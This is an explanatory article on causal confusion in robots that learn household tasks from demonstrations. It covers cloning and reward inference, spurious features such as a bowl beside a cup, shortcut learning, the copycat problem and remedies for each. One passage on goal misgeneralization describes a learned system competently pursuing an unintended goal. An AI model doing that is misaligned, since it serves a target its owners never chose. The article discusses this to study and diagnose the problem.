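# Causal confusion when household robots learn goals from their owners' demonstrations

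## Teaching a household robot by demonstration

Learning from demonstration is a way of teaching a robot a task by showing it examples instead of writing a program. A person performs the task or moves the robot through it, sensors record what happens, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour the robot can repeat alone. The approach suits homes because no manufacturer can program in advance for every kitchen and every owner's habits. Calinon (2019) makes this point about service robots in general in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*. A characteristic error of the approach is causal confusion, in which a robot can reproduce every example its owner gave and still respond to the wrong thing in the room.

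Suppose an owner wants a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup from the kitchen counter. The owner grips the arm, guides it to the cup, closes the gripper and lifts, and repeats this on several days with the cup in a few different places. A bowl happens to stand just to the left of the cup every time. Some weeks later, the bowl is at the far end of the counter. The arm moves past the cup, stops beside the bowl and closes its gripper on nothing. This scenario adapts an example from *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that learn from camera images.

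In the set-up that Dai and colleagues describe, the robot records at each moment the state of its own arm (joint angles, for instance), the action (how fast each joint moves) and the images from its cameras. The images show the cup, the bowl, the other appliances and the counter. The owner knows that the cup is the reason for the movement but never had to state it, and nothing in the recording marks it as the reason.

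### Ways of giving a demonstration

The most direct method is to guide the arm by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. The motors cancel the arm's weight so that a person can push it around, and the joint sensors log the path. The person can feel contact forces and the limits of the joints, but can steer only a few joints at once with two hands, which in practice rules out fast movements, as Calinon notes. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the work is also tiring.

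Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Robots?* that the robot's own controller is off while a person guides the arm by hand, so the log holds positions but no commands. They therefore reset the scene, let the robot replay the path, and record the commands and camera images during the replay. This keeps the demonstrator's hand out of the images, but the bowl still appears in them because resetting the scene puts it back where it was.

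Teleoperation, or steering the robot remotely, avoids the replay because the commands go straight into the log. Li and colleagues describe several devices. With a virtual-reality controller, the robot's hand copies the motion of the operator's hand. A spacemouse works more like a joystick and sets the direction and size of each movement. In puppeteering, the operator moves one robot arm and an identical arm copies it. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* that some of these paired rigs also send forces back to the operator, who can then feel the second arm touch something.

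Alternatively, the owner can do the task themselves while wearing a motion-capture suit, a tactile glove, or force sensors on the fingers. The movement is natural, but the robot's arm has different proportions and dynamics from a human's. Recording a video is easiest for the owner but leaves the robot with the most to work out. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) observes that plain copying fails because a human arm looks and moves differently from a robot arm. Video also contains no motor commands, so the robot has to infer the actions from how the scene changes. For this reason, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat learning from such recordings as a separate branch of the field.

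These methods differ considerably in how well they capture movement and force. Tsuji and colleagues report that some researchers also record muscle activity, which shows how stiffly the demonstrator held an arm. Even these recordings don't show what the demonstrator was attending to.

Older work calls this approach "programming by demonstration". Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, trace it to the factories of the early 1980s, where it promised to spare engineers the tedious work of programming each robot by hand. Early systems turned a recorded movement into if-then rules built from relations such as "close-to" and "grasp-object", and engineers defined each relation numerically. People had therefore largely decided what mattered before the robot began learning. Later systems generalised statistically across many demonstrations, the field borrowed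 ideas from the study of imitation in animals and children, and "imitation learning" became the usual name.

Roboticists of that period also called this problem "what to imitate". One common answer, as Billard and colleagues describe it, was to repeat the task under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stayed the same as essential. This rule fails in the bowl example because the gripper always ended up both at the cup and just to the right of the bowl, so the rule would treat both relations as essential. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still lists what to imitate among the basic design decisions.

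### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Two families of algorithm turn demonstrations into behaviour. The simpler one is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy (a rule from what the robot observes to what it does) to predict the demonstrator's action. If *x* stands for everything the robot observes at one moment, its own arm included, and *u* for the action the owner gave at that moment, then the input and output are

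{(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)} → π, such that π(*x*ᵢ) ≈ *u*ᵢ.

Training adjusts the policy until the average gap between predicted and recorded actions is small. Tsuji and colleagues give the usual measure of this gap, the squared distance between the two, which has no term for cups. If the trained policy has a goal at all, the goal is implicit in its movements, and an observer has to infer it from where the arm goes. The method is old but still in use. Tsuji and colleagues discuss RT-2 under this heading. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movement, and it is built on models trained on internet-scale images and text.

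Inverse reinforcement learning takes a detour. It first looks for a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the owner wants, and then searches for the policy that scores highest. In the common linear version, which Gammelli and colleagues set out, the input and output are

{τᵢ} → *R*(*x*, *u*) = **w** · **φ**(*x*, *u*), and then π* = the policy with the highest expected total of *R*.

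Each τ is one recorded trajectory, **φ** is a list of measurements such as the distance from the gripper to the cup, and **w** is a list of weights that the algorithm chooses so that the owner's behaviour counts as good.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drive across a city. A behavioural cloner learns to turn right at a particular junction because the expert did, but it has no example to copy at a junction the expert never visited. An inverse reinforcement learner might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then plan a route through streets that do not appear in the demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as asking how an expert solves a task versus asking why.

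This explains "why" only in a loose sense, because the algorithm can use only the measurements on its list. If the list includes both the distance to the cup and the distance to the spot beside the bowl, and the two rose and fell together in every demonstration, the algorithm may put the weight on either (the next section works through the algebra). But an engineer can inspect the explicit formula. If the list is short and the measurements are named, the engineer can look at **w** and notice that the bowl carries weight. A cloned policy has no such named weights to read, and a reward function that is itself a large neural network may be hardly easier to interpret.

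### Features and causal confusion

A feature is a measurable aspect of a scene or a movement, such as the position of a cup, the tilt of a mug, or the distance to a laptop. Dai and colleagues model the owner as someone who acts on a short list of relevant features and ignores everything else in view. For the cup task, the list contains the cup's position and orientation. The robot receives the whole image and has to work out which features are on the list.

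The bowl's position is an incidental feature: it accompanied the owner's actions in the demonstrations but didn't guide them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls such features "nuisance variables". It defines causal confusion, or causal misidentification, as the failure of a cloned policy because it mistakes the causes of the expert's actions. A robot that infers a reward can make the same mistake, so "causal confusion" here applies to both kinds of learner.

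The error can stay hidden for a long time. While the bowl stands beside the cup, a policy that tracks the bowl and a policy that tracks the cup produce the same movements. Testing the robot on a few demonstrations held back from training won't reveal the error, because the bowl is beside the cup in those too. The policies produce different movements only under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the robot encounters later. De Haan and colleagues explain that such a shift can change how the owner's action relates to incidental features, while its relation to the true causes stays the same. For example, if the bowl is moved, the owner still reaches for the cup.

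A household's everyday activity causes plenty of distribution shift, and the robot's own errors can cause more. A small error moves the arm to a position the owner never demonstrated, the robot's next prediction is a little worse, and the errors compound, as Gammelli and colleagues describe. These errors can make a robot fail even when it has been tracking the right object all along, which is one reason a failed fetch is hard to interpret.

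### Telling a wrong goal from poor skill

Suppose a robot tries to fetch a cup and its gripper closes on nothing. The robot may lack the skill, so it heads for the cup but closes its fingers too early, even with everything in its usual place. Or the situation may be unfamiliar. The robot fetches the cup well enough on ordinary days, but its arm stalls or wanders when there is a new tablecloth or the cup is on a high shelf. Or the robot may be competently pursuing the wrong target, steering around the kettle and lowering the gripper precisely onto an empty patch of counter.

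Machine learning researchers call the last of these goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced it for systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) widened the definition to any learning system. They look for bad behaviour in the new setting, capabilities that visibly survive there, and some other task that the system performs there almost perfectly. The system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise the failure is one of capability. Their definition does not require the system to have a desire or an inner representation of a goal. It only requires behaviour that looks like a solution to the other task, so one can say that a robot arm has the wrong target without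 claiming that it wants anything.

The distinction matters because practice and better hardware help an unskilled robot but may make things worse when the robot has the wrong target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the reward a system plans with is biased, improving its ability to predict the consequences of its actions lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In the kitchen, finer control would bring the gripper to the empty patch more reliably.

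In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a wrong goal often shows up as a loss of capability, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions. A gripper that closes on air beside a bowl looks much like one that missed. Watching more ordinary days won't settle which happened, but an intervention can. To intervene is to change one thing deliberately and see what changes with it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the logic with a lawn sprinkler. The season influences how long the sprinkler runs, so someone who sees it run for ten minutes learns something about the season, but someone who sets it to ten minutes does not, because the running time no longer depends on the season. In the demonstrations, the household's habits put the cup and the bowl side by side, and when an owner moves one of them by hand, its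 position no longer depends on those habits.

The tester first runs the task with nothing changed. If the robot fumbles, it lacks skill, and the remaining steps can wait. Otherwise, the tester moves only the cup, to a place within the stretch of counter that the demonstrations covered, and watches where the arm goes. The tester then puts the cup back, moves only the bowl, and watches the arm again.

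| The owner moves only the cup | The owner moves only the bowl | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The arm goes to the cup | The arm goes to the cup | The robot follows the cup |
| The arm goes to the empty place beside the bowl | The arm goes to the empty place beside the bowl | The robot follows the bowl: causal confusion |
| The arm goes to the cup's old place | The arm goes to the cup's usual place and picks it up | The robot returns to a fixed spot on the counter |
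| The arm stalls or wanders | The arm stalls or wanders | The situation is unfamiliar |

Moving the cup and moving the bowl are both necessary tests. If only the cup moves, a robot that follows the bowl and one that returns to a fixed spot both reach for the cup's old place beside the bowl. Moving only the bowl distinguishes them, but this test isn't enough alone, because the robot that returns to a fixed spot then picks up the cup and appears to pass. A real arm may also stop partway between the cup and the bowl, which probably means it is relying on both. A single reach proves little, so each move is worth repeating a few times.

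De Haan and colleagues ask the same kind of question about the demonstrator, namely whether changing a variable changes the expert's action. Here the answer is clearly no, since no owner reaches for empty counter because a bowl has moved. Causal confusion is a mismatch between how the expert and the robot respond to such a change. The kitchen test can expose the mismatch only for things that somebody thinks to move, and a camera image contains many things besides a cup and a bowl.

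## Why demonstrations can fit more than one goal

If nobody moves the bowl, a robot that follows the cup and a robot that follows the bowl fit the demonstrations equally well. A few lines of algebra show why for a simple kind of policy.

### Two inputs that always move together

Dai and colleagues analyze a linear policy, which multiplies each number in the observation by a weight and adds up the results. The matrix **X** contains the observations, with a row for each recorded moment and a column for each measured quantity, and a matching matrix **U** contains the owner's actions. If the owner follows fixed weights **W** and makes no mistakes, then **U** = **XW**.

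Suppose two of the columns always move together. Then there is some non-zero set of weights **V** for which **XV** = 0, because whatever one column contributes, the other cancels. All such **V** together make up the null space of **X**. Adding one of them to the owner's weights changes none of the demonstrated actions:

**X**(**W** + **V**) = **XW** + **XV** = **XW** = **U**.

Any multiple of **V** is also in the null space, so infinitely many weightings reproduce the demonstrations exactly. These weightings also produce the same actions in any new scene where the two quantities still vary together. In a scene where the quantities don't vary together, the product of the new observations and **V** is not zero, and that product is the error in the robot's action.

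For the cup and the bowl, we need only consider positions along the counter. Let *c* be the cup's position relative to its average in the demonstrations, *b* the bowl's position relative to its own average, and *u* the point where the gripper closes, measured from the cup's average. Because the bowl always stands the same distance to the left of the cup and each object is measured from its own average, *c* = *b* in every demonstration. For example, if *c* is −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 cm in five demonstrations, *b* has the same values.

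The policy is *u* = *pc* + *qb*, where *p* is the weight on the cup and *q* the weight on the bowl. The owner's weights are (1, 0). The null space consists of the multiples of (−1, 1), so any pair with *p* + *q* = 1 fits all five demonstrations perfectly. The usual least-squares formula returns the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent, the step-by-step correction that trains neural networks, ends at the same pair if both weights start at zero, because the cup and bowl inputs are identical and so both weights receive the same corrections.

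Now suppose the cup stays at its average position and the bowl is moved 30 cm to the right, so that *c* = 0 and *b* = 30.

| Weights (cup, bowl) | Error on the demonstrations | Where the gripper closes after the bowl moves |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 cm | On the cup |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 cm | 15 cm to the right of the cup |
| (0, 1) | 0 cm | 30 cm to the right of the cup |
| (3, −2) | 0 cm | 60 cm to the left of the cup |

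More demonstrations in the same layout, however many, would not change this table, because each one repeats the condition *p* + *q* = 1. One demonstration with the bowl moved adds a new condition. The owner still reaches for the cup, so 0 = 30*q*, which gives *q* = 0 and *p* = 1.

One demonstration is enough here only because there are two candidates. If the cup shares a tray with a bowl, a spoon and a sugar jar, the demonstrations determine only the sum of four weights, and finding all four takes three more demonstrations that shift the objects in independent ways. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so it offers far more candidates. Deep networks aren't linear, so they have no null space in this exact sense, but two networks can still give the same output for every recorded image and different outputs for the next one. Similarly, different weights in a reward function can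 fit the same demonstrations equally well.

### When the bowl moves a little

Nobody puts a bowl down in exactly the same place relative to a cup, and owners don't guide an arm perfectly. Write the bowl's position as *b* = *c* + *d*, where *d* is a small wobble that has nothing to do with where the cup is. The policy becomes

*u* = (*p* + *q*)*c* + *qd* + the owner's imprecision.

The cup's movements along the counter carry information about the sum of the weights. Only the wobble carries information about the bowl's weight by itself. Dai and colleagues give the standard formula for the uncertainty of least-squares weights, σ²(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹, and in this case it reduces to

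standard error of *q* ≈ σ / (*s*√*N*),

where σ is the typical size of the owner's imprecision, *s* the typical size of the wobble and *N* the number of demonstrations.

Suppose the owner is usually about 2 cm off and the bowl's position varies by about 1 cm between demonstrations. After 20 demonstrations, the standard error of the weight the robot gives to the bowl's position is 0.45, so moving the bowl 30 cm would typically put the gripper 13 cm off target. Reducing that error to 3 cm would take 400 demonstrations, or 16 if the bowl's position varied by 5 cm. Halving the variation quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

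Deliberately varying the bowl's position takes far fewer demonstrations, because the information each one gives about *q* grows with the square of the displacement. One demonstration with the bowl 30 cm out of place gives as much information as 900 with the ordinary 1 cm wobble. Adding it to the first 20 cuts the standard error from 0.45 to about 0.07.

All of this assumes that the robot measures both positions exactly. Suppose its reading of the cup is typically 2 cm off, perhaps because the cup is glass, while its reading of the bowl is exact. The bowl's position, even with its 1 cm wobble, then predicts the cup's position better than the robot's reading of the cup does. The weights that best predict the owner's actions are roughly 0.2 on the cup and 0.8 on the bowl. More demonstrations of the same kind only bring the robot closer to those weights, which make the gripper miss by 24 cm when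 the bowl moves 30 cm. The data leave no tie in this case, because relying mostly on the bowl gives the best predictions as long as the household keeps its habits.

### Why learners favour the easier feature

When several policies fit, the training process determines which one the robot ends up with. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe each observation as a mixture of a core feature, such as the shape and position of the object to pick up, and a shortcut feature, such as a background texture. An ideal policy ignores the shortcut once it has the core feature:

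P(action | core, shortcut) = P(action | core).

On this account, a policy can come to depend on the shortcut when two conditions hold. The shortcut must be correlated with the core feature in the training data, and in this setting the household produces that correlation. The shortcut must also be more available, meaning easier for the learner to extract, because the learning algorithm favors more available features.

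Tong and colleagues derive the preference for a linear model. At the start of training, the correction to each weight is proportional to the covariance between that feature and the action, which is generally larger for a feature that varies more. In the kitchen example, suppose the bowl's signal is three times as strong as the cup's, so that the two inputs are *c* and 3*b*. Gradient descent from zero raises the weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and stops at 0.1 and 0.3. The bowl now accounts for nine tenths of the reach, so moving it 30 cm makes the robot miss by 27 cm instead of 15.

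That argument covers the first steps of training. If the data have a single best fit, a linear model will usually reach it eventually, and the early advantage disappears. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that nonlinear networks behave differently. The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could independently set a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) and its availability. The core feature alone gave the right answer 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but they made it more available by amplifying its signal, in some tests 64-fold.

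Linear models were relatively unbiased. Adding one layer of nonlinear units made a network depend on the amplified feature more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks depended on it even more. With enough amplification, the networks depended more on this shortcut than on the more reliable feature.

Size in the image is a form of amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the answer. A standard vision network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable hint. They saw the same tendency in photographs of birds, where shrinking the background or removing its colour helped networks recognise birds in the wrong habitat. Earlier work that they review found that networks also rely more on features with a simple, linear relation to the answer. A big white mixing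 bowl on a dark counter has most of these advantages over a small glass cup.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a preference for some features over others can persist after training, even in a linear network. They varied how common the shortcut was, whereas Hermann and colleagues had varied the strength of its signal. In their analysis, the examples fall into groups, and the features of larger groups are learned faster and keep more influence on the final output. The size of this advantage depends on the variance within the groups. For example, suppose two groups contain 90% and 10% of the examples, and their centres are at right angles to each other and equally far from zero. If the variance within each group equals the squared distance from zero to its centre, the larger group's feature has about five times the weight of the smaller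 one's under their formula. With a hundredth of that variance, the two weights are nearly equal.

These experiments used classifiers, but behavioural cloning trains policies by the same kind of gradient descent, and a robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) failed much as these results would lead us to expect. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often with one background colour. The robot succeeded 44% of the time against the white background, which usually accompanied horizontal pulls in the demonstrations. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. The correlation was imperfect, so the demonstrations contained some evidence against relying on background colour, but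 not enough. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84%.

### More demonstrations or more varied ones

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated demonstrations with varied ones, using a real robot arm that people guided by hand. The robot had to pick up a named object, such as a coke can or a purple cube, and put it in a box. One policy learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout. Another learned from 400 divided among four layouts, three of them mirror images of the original, so the same instruction required a different reach in each.

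| Training data | Success in the original layout | Success with objects and box in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 demonstrations, one layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 400 demonstrations, four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With a single layout, training on 100 demonstrations instead of 400 made almost no difference. Across 50 trials with objects in new positions, including 10 with an unfamiliar can, the policy trained on 100 succeeded once and the policy trained on 400 succeeded three times. When the layout never changes, the object's name is enough to determine the reach, so the robot can fit the demonstrations without learning to use the object's position. The gain from training on four layouts clearly didn't come from repetition, though some of it may come from covering more of the table.

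The same pattern appears at a larger scale in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places improved steadily with the number of environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pairing of an environment with an object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairings. In *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of people filmed from their own viewpoint, new scenes also helped generalisation more than extra data from old ones beyond a certain scale, although this result comes from a proxy measure, not from robots doing the task.

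Varied demonstrations reduce causal confusion only if they break the correlation that causes it. One task in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* was to pour from a bottle into a mug and then set the bottle down on a red coaster. The rooms, bottles and mugs all varied, but the coaster was about 10 cm to the right of the mug in every environment. A robot that aims for the coaster and a robot that aims for a spot 10 cm to the right of the mug would both score well. Demonstrations from 32 kitchens with this same layout would not distinguish the two goals any better than demonstrations from one.

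The robot also has to be able to see the difference. Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the correct reach but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the new demonstrations paired nearly the same inputs with different actions, which no policy can fit. Mirroring from left to right visibly moved the landmarks and did not cause a similar drop.

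When an owner gives only a few demonstrations, there is a limit to how much they can usefully vary. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports that with few demonstrations, selecting the most diverse ones can do worse than selecting at random on harder tasks, apparently because the robot also needs several examples of similar situations to learn the movement. An owner who gives ten demonstrations is probably better off moving the bowl in two or three of them than rearranging the whole kitchen each time. On their own, though, people tend to vary their demonstrations too little. In *EgoGuide* (2026), people who recorded without guidance produced more repetitive data than those the system prompted to vary their demonstrations.

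### Why low error on held-out demonstrations is no reassurance

Demonstrations held back from training also have the bowl beside the cup, so they barely help distinguish a policy that follows the cup from one that follows the bowl, even if the bowl's position varies slightly. Suppose that in the kitchen the bowl's position varies by 1 cm, the owner's guiding is imprecise by 2 cm, and the robot measures both objects' positions exactly. A policy that follows the cup has a typical held-out error of 2 cm, and one that follows only the bowl has an error of about 2.2 cm. Few people would notice the difference. But when the bowl moves 30 cm, the policy that follows it misses by about 30 cm.

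Choosing the policy with the lower held-out error can even mean choosing the wrong one. If the robot's reading of the cup is 2 cm off, as in the glass-cup example, following the cup alone adds about 2 cm of error to its predictions, while the wrong policy, which relies mostly on the bowl, adds only 0.9 cm.

Tong and colleagues measured something similar in a cloth-folding robot. They trained six policies on different mixtures of real and artificially restyled recordings, then compared each policy's predicted movements with recorded movements it had not seen. The policy trained only on real recordings had the lowest error on videos that looked like its training data, but the highest on videos with altered lighting and colour, about 70 times that of the policies trained on the best mixtures. The restyled training videos may have given the other five policies an advantage on the altered videos,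 but ranking the policies by ordinary held-out error would still have put the most fragile one first.

Prediction error is also a poor measure of how well a physical robot performs. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that it often failed to track real-world performance, so the experimenters scored the robots by hand on tasks in unfamiliar rooms or with unfamiliar objects.

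## Robots that copy the traces of the teacher's own actions

The bowl predicted the owner's reach because the household kept putting it beside the cup. Other incidental features come from the demonstrator's own actions, whatever the household's habits. A brake light comes on because the driver has braked, and a gripper is closed because the owner closed it a moment ago. Such traces predict the next action very well, since people mostly continue what they are doing. De Haan and colleagues built their account of causal confusion around these traces.

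### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" opens with a hypothetical example in which two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other network has learned to brake only when that light is on. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the car does not brake.

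De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let *X*ₜ be everything the learner observes at time *t*, and *A*ₜ the expert's action. An unknown part of *X*ₜ causes *A*ₜ, and the rest is incidental. The previous observation and action, *Z*ₜ = [*X*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁], influence all of *X*ₜ. This makes *Z*ₜ a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. For example, a pedestrian in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which lit the lamp. The pedestrian is usually still there now, so the driver is still braking, and the lit lamp and the braking occur together in the recordings.

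Once the cloned policy is driving, its own actions determine *Z*ₜ, and the lamp no longer carries the same information. The recordings show how often the expert brakes when the lamp is on, P(*A* | *X*), but safe driving depends on how often the expert would brake if somebody switched the lamp on by hand, P(*A* | do(*X*)). De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the effect of every such intervention must have the correct causal graph.

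### Adding the previous action to the input

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" produced the error on purpose in five standard test tasks: MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. In the version called "Confounded", the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the input or as a small symbol in a corner of the game screen. In "Original", random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

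All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the Original policies approached the expert's score, but the Confounded policies needed far more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the Confounded policy had a lower prediction error than the Original policy but played worse.

For evidence from a more realistic setting, de Haan and colleagues reproduce Wang and colleagues' 2019 results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the current view and the car's recent path, and the other received only the current view. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

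| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the recordings better and drove about half as far. This is the expected symptom of causal confusion, though the table alone can't show which part of the history the policy relied on.

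### Searching for the inputs that matter

Recordings alone did not identify what caused the expert's actions. In Confounded MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the current one, between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits shared by the two true causes. Statisticians would normally check whether a feature still carries information about the current action once the previous moment is known. Here all three features fell below 0.03 bits, because in a deterministic simulator the previous moment already fixes the current state. A standard causal discovery algorithm would therefore find no causes of the expert's action in the current state.

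De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment. With *n* features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. They write a graph as a list *G* of ones and zeros and train a single network on all of them:

action = *f*([*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*]),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that a zero in *G* blanks out that feature. Training draws a new random *G* each time. The finished network contains a policy for every subset of features, about a billion of them for the 30 features used in Pong.

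The learner can search for the right subset of features through trial runs. It picks a subset, performs the task with it and records the total reward. A linear regression over the runs so far scores each feature, and the next subset is more likely to include high-scoring features. Alternatively, the learner can query the expert. It collects situations by running a mixture of its policies, picks those in which the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. Subsets that predict the expert's answers well score highly.

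With trial runs, the method came close to the Original score on MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes, and it identified the true causes. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy that used the same compressed images without the added symbol.

The natural comparison for expert queries is DAgger, a widely used method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. DAgger runs the learner's current policy, gets the correct actions from the expert for the situations the learner reaches, adds them to the training data and retrains. Because it doesn't try to identify which features matter, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach rewards that the targeted search reached with far fewer. But the targeted queries closed only part of the gap to Original, and they didn't help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreeing with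 the expert's individual actions is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

They acknowledge that they planted the confusing feature themselves and tested the remedy only in these simple settings. The search also relies on each input number describing one thing. When they scrambled MountainCar's three inputs into mixtures, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the games, they had to train a separate network to break the screen into distinct factors, which reduced performance somewhat. Images from a kitchen camera would also have to be broken into factors, and someone would have to score each trial run.

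### The copycat problem

In practice, the driver's last action isn't shown on the screen, but a policy with memory can infer it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The recorded driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then uses the throttle at every step. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the recording at every step except the switch from brake to throttle, but on the road it would keep braking and never leave the junction.

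This copycat problem is likely wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover the last action from its recent observations. For example, two consecutive camera frames are enough to show whether a car is slowing down.

To test for this copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first on the expert's runs and then on the cloned policy's. In all six simulated robots, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. The more repetitive a cloned policy was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies for a running robot never started to run.

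Their fix works on the policy's internal summary of recent observations. A second network, the adversary, is trained to reconstruct the previous action from this summary, and training penalises the policy whenever the adversary succeeds. The adversary also receives the correct current action, so the policy is penalised only for information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already contain. The summary can then keep what the two actions share, which matters because the previous action helps predict the current one. Training raises the uncertainty *H*(*A*ₜ₋₁ | *e*ₜ, *A*ₜ), where *e*ₜ is the summary. A further penalty keeps the summary short.

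The rewards below come from three of the six robots, with velocity readings withheld so that the policy needs its memory.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with memory | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Feature search of de Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Cloning with the copycat fix | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
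| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The feature search did worse than plain cloning here, probably because it couldn't separate the inputs into distinct factors. The copycat fix did much better without further help from the expert. On Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward while increasing the policy's error on held-out demonstrations about tenfold.

The fix requires the designer to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. It worked on joint readings, but Wen and colleagues report that the improvement with camera images was not yet significant.

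### Starting each demonstration at random

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for a way to remove confusing inputs without expert queries or a reward for each run. An experimenter can usually control how a demonstration begins, so they have the experimenter set the starting state at random. The expert then performs the task as usual.

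At the first moment there is no earlier action for a brake light to reflect, so the light is unrelated to the randomly chosen starting state. A feature that the expert uses must depend on some part of that state that also affects what the expert does soon afterwards. The algorithm tests each feature for both statistical dependences and masks it if no part of the starting state passes both tests. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under their assumptions, the algorithm almost never masks something the expert relies on.

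The researchers tested masking on a simulated pole balanced on a cart and on a simulated two-jointed arm. A coloured square or a moving red dot in the image showed the previous action. The masked policies clearly beat plain cloning on both tasks and came close to policies for which the researchers had covered the square or dot by hand, although a gap remained for the arm. Like the earlier feature search, the method first had to break the images into separate factors, and imperfect separation probably explains the gap.

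In a kitchen, random starts would mean putting the cup, the bowl and the robot's arm in unrelated places before every demonstration. That would remove the correlation between the positions of the cup and the bowl without any algorithm, but the correlation between one action and the next would return as soon as the owner started to move. Masking is therefore more useful for traces of the owner's earlier actions than for objects such as the bowl.

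### Memory in current robot arms

Robot designers have mostly avoided the copycat problem by leaving out memory. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *BPP* that the best-performing robot policies typically use only the current observation. A robot with such a policy can't remember which drawers it has searched or how many spoonfuls of sugar it has added.

Recent policies also fail differently from the ones Wen and colleagues studied. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar predictability test to two kinds of policy on simulated arm tasks. Older regression policies, which output a single best guess, still repeated their earlier actions more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of movements, had the opposite fault: their actions depended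 on earlier ones roughly 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did.

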